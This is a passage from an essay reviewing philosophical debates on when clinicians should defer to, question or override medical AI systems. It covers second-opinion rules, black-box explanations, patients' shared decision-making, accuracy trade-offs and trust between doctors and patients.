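They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second opinion from another physician if the system contradicts her diagnosis, but need do nothing more if the system confirms it. They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before he can discuss it. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. The analogy is more persuasive about responsibility than about belief, since the colleague's death does not make his diagnosis weaker evidence.

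Whether the rule would make diagnoses more accurate depends on the second doctor. The system that is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the doctor who is right in 80 will disagree in 26 if their errors are independent. If a second doctor, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, gives an opinion on those 26 without knowing who said what, and the majority opinion is followed, it will be right in about 21 of them. The system alone was right in 18, so overall accuracy rises from 90 cases to about 93. When the second doctor agrees with the first, the two are right 64% of the time, even though the system is more accurate than either doctor alone.

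But doctors learn from the same textbooks. If the second doctor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, she will back him whenever he disagrees with the system, so the system will always be overruled and accuracy will fall to 80 percent. Hirmiz similarly objects that the rule wastes the system in the very cases where it has detected something no human would. Hirmiz proposes that doctors consult several experts when the stakes are high, and report the system's unexplained recommendation to researchers even if every expert rejects it.

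In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand object to the other half of the rule, arguing that agreement needs justifying too, because a doctor and a system may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence. Hirmiz replies that a reliable system's confirmation is useful even without an explanation. Different reasons may even make agreement more reassuring, because two sources that work differently are less likely to make the same mistake.

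A doctor's agreement with an AI system is much weaker evidence for a diagnosis if the doctor saw the system's output first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, accept that some doctors may check the output first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest relying on doctors' ethics or building a system that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made. The second safeguard seems more reliable when doctors are busy.

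### What the disagreement is about

Many medical disagreements are less clear-cut than whether a lesion is malignant. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, agrees that the scan shows a clot but would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

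Dr Parker and the system might disagree because they have different evidence. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners, while the system may be relying mainly on the scan. Or both might have the bleeding history but weigh it differently. Or the difference might be one of values, since the system's recommendation is cautious about another clot and Dr Parker's is cautious about a bleed.

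These distinctions help in applying Lange's rule. If Dr Parker knows something that the system had no record of, she has grounds to reconsider its recommendation. If the dispute is about how much bleeding risk to accept to prevent a clot, the system's record at predicting either event can't settle it, and the patient's view matters more than anyone's accuracy. Her case is weaker if she and the system have the same facts and she weighs them differently, because statistical formulas have tended to combine known risk factors at least as well as clinicians do.

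Pozzi and colleagues reject deferring, overruling and seeking a second opinion as general policies, and they don't want a standard protocol for disagreements. Consulting a second doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and that doctor could recommend a third treatment. They suggest that disagreement can be productive. For example, Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which she wouldn't have considered without the system. That may be so, but if the patient needs either full treatment or none, a short course could be the worst of the three options.

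Some disagreements also cannot stay open. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach complaint and would arrange an outpatient appointment, while the AI system reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises admission. The doctor can remain undecided about the diagnosis, but she has to decide tonight whether to admit the patient. Here too, she should probably admit the patient even if she thinks the alarm is false.

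### Whether the default collapses

Lange's rule can look unstable. When none of the exceptions applies, the doctor defers, just as a believer in preemption would want. Such a person could accept most of the exceptions too, because a system that is outside its domain, known to be biased or contradicted by an equal arguably has no authority on the question, and so can't preempt the doctor's reasons. Only the exception for new evidence lets the doctor weigh her own reasons. If she reads it strictly, it will hardly ever apply and she'll in effect be practising preemption, but a loose reading will make it always apply, because every doctor has noticed something about her patient that nobody typed into the system.

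The best reply is that new evidence entitles the doctor to adjust the verdict, but only sometimes to reject it. Lange suggests this when he says that a user with fresh reasons can either ask the system for an updated assessment or weigh those reasons against its conclusion. Suppose the system reports a 90% chance of disease and the doctor has her reassuring finding, with its likelihood ratio of 0.2. The chance falls to 64%, so she should still think the patient is probably sick. To bring it below 50%, she would need a finding more than nine times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, and few hunches are that strong. But by adjusting the estimate at all, she has done what preemption forbids, and the drop from 90% to 64% could well change which test she orders next.

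This reply makes the rule harder to follow. Doctors will mostly have to guess at likelihood ratios, and Meehl and his colleagues found that clinicians who are allowed to make exceptions make too many. A crude rule that doctors follow consistently might work better than a subtle one with many exceptions. Hospitals could limit the exceptions by asking doctors to name the new finding before they override the system. A colleague can check a specific reason such as "mark unchanged since childhood, not entered" more easily than "didn't look right to me".

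### Reliability without authority

The obstetricians and midwives whom Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed wanted something close to Lange's arrangement from the planned system. They cared most about accuracy and mostly didn't mind whether a company or a university had built it, but they wanted to see how its developers had tested it. One midwife asked "under what circumstances does it work", and an obstetrician wanted to know its sensitivity, specificity and the number of heart-rate traces it was based on. Clinicians need answers like these to tell whether a patient falls outside the validated domain.

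Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that the thirteen clinicians wanted to trust *that* the system's output was correct without trusting *in* the system. They argue that treating it as an authority would require clinicians to be prepared to change their beliefs because of what it reported, whereas these clinicians meant only to incorporate a reliable system into their decisions. That contrast is too sharp. Reliable information is of little use to a midwife unless she sometimes changes her mind because of it. She can still decide whether the system suits the woman she is caring for and what to do about its result.

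Several of the clinicians also wanted a single risk score that covers the whole clinical picture. One obstetrician explained that they currently interpret the heart-rate trace and then look at other features, such as the mother's temperature and the progress of labour. If they did the same with a combined score, they would count a fever twice, so they would need to know exactly what the score included. The more it included, the fewer good reasons they would have to depart from it. One midwife thought technology would never replace "noticing something slightly different about a person" and acting on instinct. She may be right, but she described this instinct as unquantifiable, which makes it very hard to know how much it should count against the score.

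## Whether advice that cannot be explained can bind a clinician

A doctor can know a skin-lesion classifier's error rates, and which patients its developers tested it on, without knowing why it classified a particular mole as malignant. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a system a black box. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out two views on whether a doctor may use a black box's output.

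On the Validation View, a clinician may use an AI system's advice if the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests used for drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, she may use the advice only if someone gives her an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. The two views conflict over well-tested systems whose outputs nobody can explain.

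A doctor can't have a duty to rely on an output that she isn't justified in using. Under the Explanation View, the duty Bjerring and Busch describe therefore doesn't arise for an unexplained black box, however accurate it is. Opacity doesn't rule out the duty under the Validation View, but showing that a doctor must use an output requires more than showing that she may.

Medical students seem to be divided in a similar way. *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding* (Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 German medical students about two imagined systems, one for guiding abdominal surgery and one for planning the treatment of chronic kidney disease. The students wanted proof that such systems benefit patients. Some thought such proof was enough, because doctors should choose whatever does the least harm statistically. Others thought doctors must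 also understand how the system works, so that they can judge its output for the individual patient. Some combined the two positions.

### Three things called explanation

A doctor who asks why a system classified a lesion as malignant could be asking any of three questions.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| How does the model work? | It adds up points for border, colour and diameter, and flags any total above six. |
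| Which features drove this output? | Mainly the dark area at the lower edge. |
| Why does the patient have the disease? | Years of sunlight damaged the DNA in his skin cells. |

A typical image classifier has millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so nobody can briefly explain how it works. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining one output at a time. A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Another method, SHAP, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 50%, SHAP might add 25 percentage points for the lesion's colour and 20 for the patient's age, and subtract 5 for the lesion's small diameter.

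These are post hoc explanations, which *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes as approximations that a separate method builds from a system's inputs and outputs. They don't tell the doctor why her patient has melanoma. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly observes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that researchers who write about "explanation" usually mean an account of how a model works, not of how the world works.

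### Reliability without an explanation

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a detailed philosophical case for trusting black boxes. They defend computational reliabilism, which Durán and a co-author first developed for computer simulations. On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a black box reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, medical staff are justified in believing its dose is right, even though they can't follow the calculation.

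The formal definition is meant to distinguish reliability from luck. The next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system whose earlier results were right by chance. A classifier that guesses at random between two answers will get five lesions in a row right about once in 32 attempts, so a short run of successes proves little. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators that a system is reliable:

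- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model.
- **A history of use.** People have built and run such systems before, with successes and failures on record.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists in the field have assessed the system and its results.

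A GP can't check most of this herself, so she has to rely on published tests, regulators and her hospital's records, as she does for laboratory tests. She also needs evidence from a setting like her own. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

They are inconsistent about how much transparency this requires. They present computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't need transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

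A bigger difficulty is that reliability figures describe groups of patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 lesions are on light skin, where a system is right 93% of the time, and 100 are on dark skin, where it is right 63% of the time. It is right in 90% of cases overall, and a doctor who knows only that figure will be far too confident about a patient with dark skin. Testing the two groups separately would reveal the problem without explaining any output. But nobody can test every subgroup, and an explanation might expose a fault that the tests missed. If a heat map shows that the classifier responded to a ruler lying beside the mole, the doctor has a reason to doubt its output. The chance of finding such faults is probably her best reason to want to know which features drove an output.

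### Lithium, causes and correlations

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that when causes are only partly understood, careful testing matters more than explanation.

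Lithium shows that doctors can rely on a treatment without knowing how it works in the body. It is a weaker precedent for relying on a classifier without knowing which features of the input drove its output. A trial of lithium tests the same substance that doctors later prescribe, but a classifier produces a separate output for each patient, and some of those outputs might result from a smudge on the lens. A blood test is a closer comparison, and doctors trust blood tests partly because laboratories know what can interfere with them.

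Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, think London overlooks what gives doctors their authority. They draw on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who holds that a doctor is an authority because she knows how to apply a good method of inquiry, and so can tell a patient what counts as a good reason to believe something. Medicine's method, they say, is to form hypotheses and test them against data to find causes. Machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without needing a theory of what connects them, and its findings may not hold outside the setting the data came from. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that AI is a useful tool and not an authority as long as medicine seeks causes as well as accurate correlations.

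They agree that doctors often act without knowing the cause, but reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, for instance through randomised trials. In their view, anyone who accepts something merely because it works does so for pragmatic reasons, not epistemic ones.

London has good answers to this. A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing how, and he wants developers to test AI systems in trials too. If a classifier was right about 90 of the last 100 lesions like this one, that record is evidence about this lesion as well as a pragmatic reason to rely on the classifier. Diagnosis often needs only a reliable sign of disease, and the sign doesn't have to be a cause, just as a rash helps a doctor recognise measles without causing it.

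Correlations are more dangerous when a doctor is deciding what to do. London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general. The rating was correct, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a doctor who took it as a reason to send an asthmatic patient home might have killed him. London concludes that doctors should use a system only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it. That seems right, but somebody has to know enough about causes to see that predicting deaths under normal care and deciding who needs intensive care are different tasks. Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument is therefore stronger against AI that recommends treatment than against AI that diagnoses. But even when AI recommends treatment, calling it a tool doesn't show that a doctor may disregard it.

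### What a doctor can tell her patient

Holm's defence of the Explanation View is also about treatment. Evidence-based medicine requires doctors to combine the best research evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values. Holm argues that this involves shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate on the basis of shared information. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a black box recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed and lists the likely side effects. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to have good results than the alternatives, so they have little to deliberate about.

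The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the Explanation View as Holm defines it. He accepts that a doctor may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because it is accurate, and asks for an explanation only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. Those principles probably don't apply when a radiologist uses AI to decide which scans to read first.

An explanation of the output is also probably not what the woman needs most. If she asks why she should lose both breasts, hearing that an inherited gene variant weighed heavily in the recommendation might help. Her doctor could add that the variant makes a second cancer more likely, but that would be the doctor's explanation of the disease. She might learn more from her chances of survival with each operation, which don't explain how the system works. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that what threatens patients'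 choices is a system that offers only one treatment, and that it should instead rank the suitable ones.

Durán and Jongsma agree with Holm that a doctor needs more than a reliable output before she acts. They imagine a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could believe the output and put the baby's safety first. Justified belief in an output is therefore necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient. None of the three kinds of explanation would settle this disagreement, because the doctors differ over which risk to take.

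Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, is more worried about opacity. Funer argues that a doctor's authority depends on her being able to give reasons for her advice. A patient who is anxious about a Covid vaccine, for example, can ask her where the figures for rare side effects come from and what they mean for him. Funer replies to London that patients can question a doctor even if her reasoning is obscure, but can't question an opaque system in this way. Funer also objects that many medical decisions, such as whether to continue life support, involve moral questions that the lithium example leaves out. In Funer's view, a doctor who adopts an output she can't interpret loses her authority on that point and can't take responsibility for the recommendation.

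Questioning a doctor may be less revealing than Funer supposes. Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. A doctor can also answer many questions about a black-box AI system, such as how often it is wrong about patients like the one being treated. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them.

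The point about values is harder to answer. If developers designed a system to maximise years of life, a doctor needs to know this before she recommends its choice to someone who cares more about avoiding pain. This is information about how the system works, but its developers can provide it even if nobody can follow its calculations.

### Whether an explanation gives the real grounds

Holm considers two criticisms of post hoc explanations. The first is that a heat map of a lung shows which areas mattered to the output but not what about them mattered, and the doctor will probably assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. Holm suggests adding text that names the relevant features. The second is that a post hoc explanation is only a plausible rationale, which may have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Holm replies that the ideal gas law is also a simplification,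 yet it helps people understand real gases.

Adding an explanation to a model's advice doesn't help if the explanation is wrong. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even perfect agreement on outputs wouldn't prove that the explanation and the model use the same grounds. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in her data. A second model that used race could reproduce many of these predictions, but it would wrongly explain them by race, which the original model never used.

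Heat maps have a similar weakness. Rudin shows two for the same picture of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, and they look almost identical. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Durán and Jongsma add that an explanation method may itself be opaque, in which case the doctor has no more reason to trust it than the system it is meant to explain.

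Physicists can use the ideal gas law because they have measured how closely gases follow it and know when it fails. Holm accepts that explanation methods must reach the standard of tested scientific models, and thinks it is too early to assume they won't. Until they do, his requirement is too easy to meet, since a misleading explanation could satisfy it. The Explanation View should require an explanation from a method that researchers have tested, so the view depends on validation too.

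Hatherley and colleagues, who include Bjerring, defend post hoc explanations without claiming that they are faithful. They argue that an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how an output would change if the patient's details were different, and so judge how much weight to give it. This is an empirical claim, and the experiments they cite have mixed results. They also recommend adding institutional explanations, a term from Theunissen and Browning's *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022). These cover how developers designed a system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. This information is evidence of reliability, so it fits the Validation View at least as well as the Explanation View.

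### Models that people can read

Rudin wants developers to build models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Rudin and her colleagues compared algorithms for predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid and found that they differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped them find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

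A readable model would also help a doctor combine its output with what she knows. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but many may not know this. Doctors can make the opposite mistake and double-count a finding that the system has already used. With a readable model, a doctor could see whether the finding was included and how much it counted.

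Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each one wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

The case for interpretable models is weaker for photographs and scans. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images and that interpretability is harder to define for image models, though she thinks developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable systems would defeat the purpose of using AI. But their objection to opaque explanation methods doesn't apply to a short list of rules, which needs no second system to explain it.

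A hospital has no good medical reason to buy a black box if a readable model is just as accurate. If the black box finds 95 of 100 cancers and the readable model finds 90, the five extra patients are a strong reason to choose the black box, and London would say that finding them matters more than the doctor's understanding. But a small advantage in accuracy on test data may disappear if doctors can't see what the system has left out. London reports that the pneumonia researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model because they could adjust the weight it gave to asthma.

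### When the doctor and a black box disagree

Opacity seems most troubling when a system contradicts the doctor. Funer describes this as a stalemate between the doctor's reasons and the system's accuracy, in which the doctor has no rational way to choose because the system doesn't disclose its reasons. This is too pessimistic, since the doctor can combine the system's error rates with her own findings in a Bayesian calculation, even if some of the numbers are guesses. But she often can't tell whether a particular output is one of the system's more reliable ones.

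A statement of how certain the system is might help more than an explanation would. Holm quotes the philosopher Thomas Grote and his co-author Philipp Berens, who write that a patient may be ill-equipped to consent without enough information about "the confidence of a given diagnosis or the rationale of a treatment prediction". A system can report its confidence without giving a rationale. Suppose it marks 20 of its 100 outputs as uncertain, and is right in 78 of the 80 confident cases and 12 of the 20 uncertain ones, or 90 in all. The doctor is right in 65 of the confident cases and 15 of the uncertain ones, or 80 in all. If she follows the system when it is confident and her own judgement when it isn't, she will be right in 93 cases, more than either would get right alone.

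A clinician can use an AI system's stated confidence in place of an explanation when deciding whether to trust its output, but only if that confidence is accurate for her own patients. A classifier can report 99% confidence about a kind of lesion that was missing from its training data. Stated confidence is less useful when she has evidence of her own to add. If she knows that a mole itches, for example, the confidence figure doesn't show whether the system had that information. A list of the system's inputs would show this, but not how much the itch counted.

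Funer proposes that systems should be more interpretable the more morally significant the decision, but doesn't want to ban black boxes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, finds the case against black boxes compelling for autonomous systems but not for medical AI in general. That distinction makes sense for safety, because a doctor who reviews each case can catch some of the errors that an explanation might have exposed.

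Funer's proposal is hard to apply in emergencies, when doctors must make some of their most serious decisions with the least time to study an explanation. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024) argue in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that a well-designed black box might then be ethically preferable to an explainable system that doesn't work as promised. A doctor who has only minutes to decide whether to give a premature baby antibiotics may be better off knowing in advance how often the system is wrong about similar babies than trying to interpret a heat map at the bedside.

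## What following AI does to patients' choices and trust

Most medical decisions are less urgent than whether to give a premature baby antibiotics, and patients usually expect to take part in them. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who meets her obligation to rely on a more accurate black-box system gives up part of what they call patient-centred medicine.

Patient-centred medicine has two ideals. Doctors should treat patients as people whose values and circumstances affect their health. If a man dies of lung cancer, for instance, the depression or unemployment behind his smoking may explain his death better than the cancer does. Doctors should also treat patients as equal partners, and aim for what Bjerring and Busch, quoting Epstein and colleagues, call "shared information, shared deliberation, and shared mind". In a state of shared mind, doctor and patient both understand what the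 symptoms are and how they bear on the diagnosis and possible treatments.

Bjerring and Busch think that using black-box AI as decision support threatens the ideal of partnership between doctor and patient. It doesn't threaten the ideal of treating patients as people, since the two can still discuss what matters to the patient.

### Mary's question

Bjerring and Busch imagine a neural network that predicts an aggressive type of breast cancer far better than any human expert. It was trained on the records of millions of patients and uses hundreds of variables. A doctor enters the details of a patient called Mary, and the network estimates her risk at 92%. He believes the estimate and tells her. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and he can't answer, because nobody in medicine knows why those variables are linked to the disease.

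Bjerring and Busch hold that Mary can decide rationally only if she can understand the medical information and use it to pursue her own goals. Her doctor doesn't know the reasons behind the system's output, so he can't pass them on. He could tell her that the system has analysed a great many people like her and is very reliable, but Bjerring and Busch doubt that this is even minimally informative. The same problem arises in the treatment case that Holm borrows. If Mary would much rather have hormonal treatment than lose both breasts, she'll want to know why the system gives that treatment such a low chance of success.

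Even without an explanation, a reliable risk estimate of 92% is more useful to Mary than they suggest. It gives her good reason to consider preventive surgery or frequent scans, and she can discuss both with her doctor. But she can't learn from it whether she could lower the risk herself, or whether the system has accounted for something unusual about her, and those are probably the main things she wants to know when she asks why.

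Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that Mary's case is extreme and that many medical systems will be less opaque. They also mention evidence that cancer patients differ in how much they want to be involved in decisions. Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, give such differences more weight. They compare the doctor to a car mechanic, who knows far more than the customer about gearboxes and does the customer no injustice by giving a very simple explanation. The mechanic would be wrong to refuse to explain when asked, but the customer is free to drop the car off and collect it later without asking. They argue that patients should likewise have the option of an explanation, and that neither patients nor doctors have a duty to reason together about every piece of AI advice.

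So the conflict arises less often than Bjerring and Busch suggest, because many patients won't ask for an explanation. It still arises for patients like Mary, who has asked for one that her doctor can't give.

### Whether ordinary medicine is any clearer

Bjerring and Busch expect the objection that doctors have always made opaque decisions, which is London's point about lithium. They answer it in stages.

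A GP may not know how a new blood test works, but someone does and could explain it if necessary, whereas no one can do this for a black box. Some drugs work in ways nobody understands, but the doctor can still tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers measured the effect and how large it was. A neural network's prediction, by contrast, might depend on a combination of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would mean nothing to anyone.

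That comparison isn't quite fair. The facts about the drug come from the trials that tested it, whereas the jumble comes from inside the network. A good validation study of the network would supply the same sort of facts. Mary's doctor could tell her how old the women in the study were, and how many of those with a score like hers went on to develop cancer. If such facts are enough for shared deliberation about a drug, they should be enough for Mary. The blood test is a better example for Bjerring and Busch, since laboratories know what can interfere with it.

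They also argue that opacity changes whom the patient has to trust. Suppose a patient refuses a useful treatment because he has misunderstood it. His doctor can normally explain her reasons for recommending it. Even if no one knows why the treatment works, she can appeal to her own expertise, and he may accept the treatment because he trusts her as a person. With a black box, she and the patient both know that the system is reliable but not why it recommends the treatment, so he may start to regard the system as the expert and her as its messenger.

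A doctor who thinks her patient will reject a black box's recommendation may have to choose between recommending a treatment less likely to cure him and recommending the better one at the risk that he ignores it. Holm and Ploug rule out winning him over by telling him only the reassuring facts about the system. They object to the idea that an explanation succeeds if it produces trust, because a doctor who hides a system's weaknesses to win trust doesn't deserve it.

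### The price of a missed case

The claim that an AI system is more accurate than a doctor can conceal a judgement about what matters to patients. This concern is separate from the only complaint so far, which is that nobody can explain the system.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. An AI system has 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity, compared with 85% and 93% for a doctor.

| | AI system | Doctor |
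|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 8 | 15 |
| False alarms | 990 | 693 |
| Correct verdicts | 9,002 | 9,292 |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 91% | 89% |

The doctor classifies more patients correctly, but the system has the better average of sensitivity and specificity, so its developers could truthfully report that it outperforms her. Neither figure shows which of them a patient should prefer. The system finds 7 more ill patients but raises 297 more false alarms, so it is preferable only if missing one ill patient is worse than raising about 42 false alarms.

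Accepting more false alarms to find more patients who are ill is very likely worthwhile for a fast-growing cancer with a harmless follow-up test, but it may well not be for a slow-growing cancer with a follow-up operation that leaves some patients incontinent. The number of extra false alarms for each extra patient found also depends on where the doctor works. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are ill, the same system would find 70 more of them and raise 270 more false alarms, which is only about 4 for each extra patient found.

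Developers can sometimes remove the dilemma by moving the cut-off. If a higher cut-off gave the system a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, it would miss 15 patients, as the doctor does, and raise only 495 false alarms. It would then be better than her however one weighs missed cases against false alarms. Bjerring and Busch's duty applies only to systems that are superior in every respect, so it would cover this version but not the original. A hospital that buys the original has accepted someone else's judgement of how bad a missed case is.

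Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, cites an argument by Birch and colleagues that an AI system's threshold may not fit a patient's attitude to risk. For example, one patient might accept any number of biopsies to avoid missing a cancer, while another who has had three unnecessary biopsies might dread a fourth.

### Rankings with values built in

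The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a similar worry about treatment in *Computer knows best?* (2019). According to Hatherley, her example is Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life above those likely to preserve its quality.

Suppose one treatment gives a patient 30 months to live, 12 of them with severe side effects, and another gives her 26 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. A system that ranks treatments by length of life will place the first above the second. If she cares most about the months she can enjoy, the second is better, because it gives her 24 of them instead of 18. Even perfect predictions wouldn't change the system's ranking, because it depends on what the developers chose to maximise.

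McDougall calls for "value-flexibility", so that patients' own priorities can shape what a system recommends. A cruder solution would have the system report its predictions for each treatment and leave the ranking to the patient and her doctor.

Hatherley is less worried. He points out that a textbook that recommends strict control of blood sugar, despite the risk of levels falling too low, has values built in, and that doctors differ in how sure they need to be before making a diagnosis. He argues that an AI system's values needn't interfere with a patient's choice as long as the doctor knows what those values are and the system only assists her.

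This is a good defence of using such systems, but it leaves little room for a duty to defer to their rankings. The doctor protects her patient by noticing that the system ranked a treatment first for the wrong reason and recommending another. She may still have a duty to believe the predictions of 30 and 26 months.

### Advice that a doctor cannot check in time

A doctor may feel bound to follow an AI system even if nobody has shown that it is more accurate than she is. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) describe how this could happen in life-critical care. The three philosophers, from Delft University of Technology, call the highly digitised settings in which clinicians now work "artificial epistemic niches".

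Suppose an intensive-care system warns that a patient is about to go into septic shock, but the doctor examines him and finds nothing alarming. The system may have picked up something she missed, or it may have misread a loose sensor, and she can't find out which before she has to decide. If she ignores the warning and he dies, she will have taken a risk with his life that she couldn't justify at the time. On the Delft account, she is therefore morally obliged to follow the warning because she can't assess it on the spot. Dependence on a system becomes harmful when it creates this obligation, because the doctor remains nominally free to disagree but can't responsibly do so.

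The intensive-care doctor's duty arises because she can't rule out that the system is right. This isn't quite the duty Bjerring and Busch describe, which comes from the system's superior record. It also isn't defensive medicine, because she is thinking only of her patient.

But complying can be risky too. If the warning has a 20% chance of being correct, she should treat the patient only if failing to treat a sick man is more than four times as bad as treating a healthy one. That is probably true when the treatment is a dose of antibiotics, but much less obviously true when it is emergency surgery. And if the system had reported that a patient who looked desperately ill was fine, she could hardly claim that complying was the safe course. The Delft argument therefore works best for alarms whose recommended response would do little harm if the alarm were false. She may not know at three in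 the morning how often such alarms are false, but if she does, she has some justification for overriding even one of these.

Pozzi and colleagues seek a remedy in the design of the niche, which seems right, since the doctor can't do much about the problem during the emergency. For example, a hospital might have the alarm display the readings it is based on, so that she could see the loose sensor herself.

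### Relying on the system and trusting the doctor

Hatherley contrasts a burglar, who merely relies on a homeowner's routine, with Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness. Brendan's GP, Dr Smith, has looked after him for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will help. He relies on her, but he also trusts her.

Philosophers explain the difference in several ways. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, Brendan counts on Dr Smith's goodwill. For Russell Hardin, Brendan believes that she takes his interests into account because they are his. Others think that he has a moral expectation of her, so that she would wrong him if she didn't try. Hatherley argues that an AI system meets none of these conditions. It has no goodwill or motives, and if it makes a fatal mistake, people will blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital.

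Hatherley thinks that if doctors have to defer to AI systems, patients will end up relying on the systems for judgements they used to trust their doctors to make, and trust between doctor and patient will weaken. This concerns him partly for practical reasons, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and stick to their treatment. He accepts that a system used as just another instrument, like a stethoscope, would have little effect on trust.

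His argument is a prediction, and he gives no evidence that patients trust doctors less when those doctors follow AI. Brendan probably trusts Dr Smith to do her best for him, not to read scans better than anything else could, and doing her best might mean following a system that reads them better. He would have more reason to feel let down if she ignored the system out of pride than if she followed it. But if she accepted its reading every time without thinking, he would be right to wonder what her 15 years of knowing him had added.

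### Nickel's reply

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, argues that a clinician can trust an AI system in a fuller sense than Hatherley allows. On his account, she trusts it when she gives it discretionary authority, letting it settle a question that no rule answers in advance. This counts as trust only if she does it because she expects the system to answer well and thinks it ought to, given its purpose. A doctor who used to judge for herself which frail patients needed extra care, and now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score, has handed over some of her discretion.

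Nickel places the obligation on the people who design and deploy the software, not on the software itself, because they invited her trust. She has probably never met them, but Nickel thinks she can still trust them, just as someone quarantined at home can come to trust a parcel courier they never see.

In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) objects that people also expect an automatic pencil sharpener to do what it is for, yet nobody trusts one. He adds that if the obligations belong to the developers, then the clinician trusts the developers and merely relies on their product. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI makes it easier for companies and hospitals to avoid blame when it harms someone.

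The pencil sharpener isn't a very good counterexample, because nobody asks it to settle a question. The point about developers is stronger, but it is compatible with Nickel's view. He deliberately leaves open whether trust in AI is really trust in the people behind it, and outlines how it could be. Both philosophers hold those people responsible, so much of their disagreement is over the word "trust".

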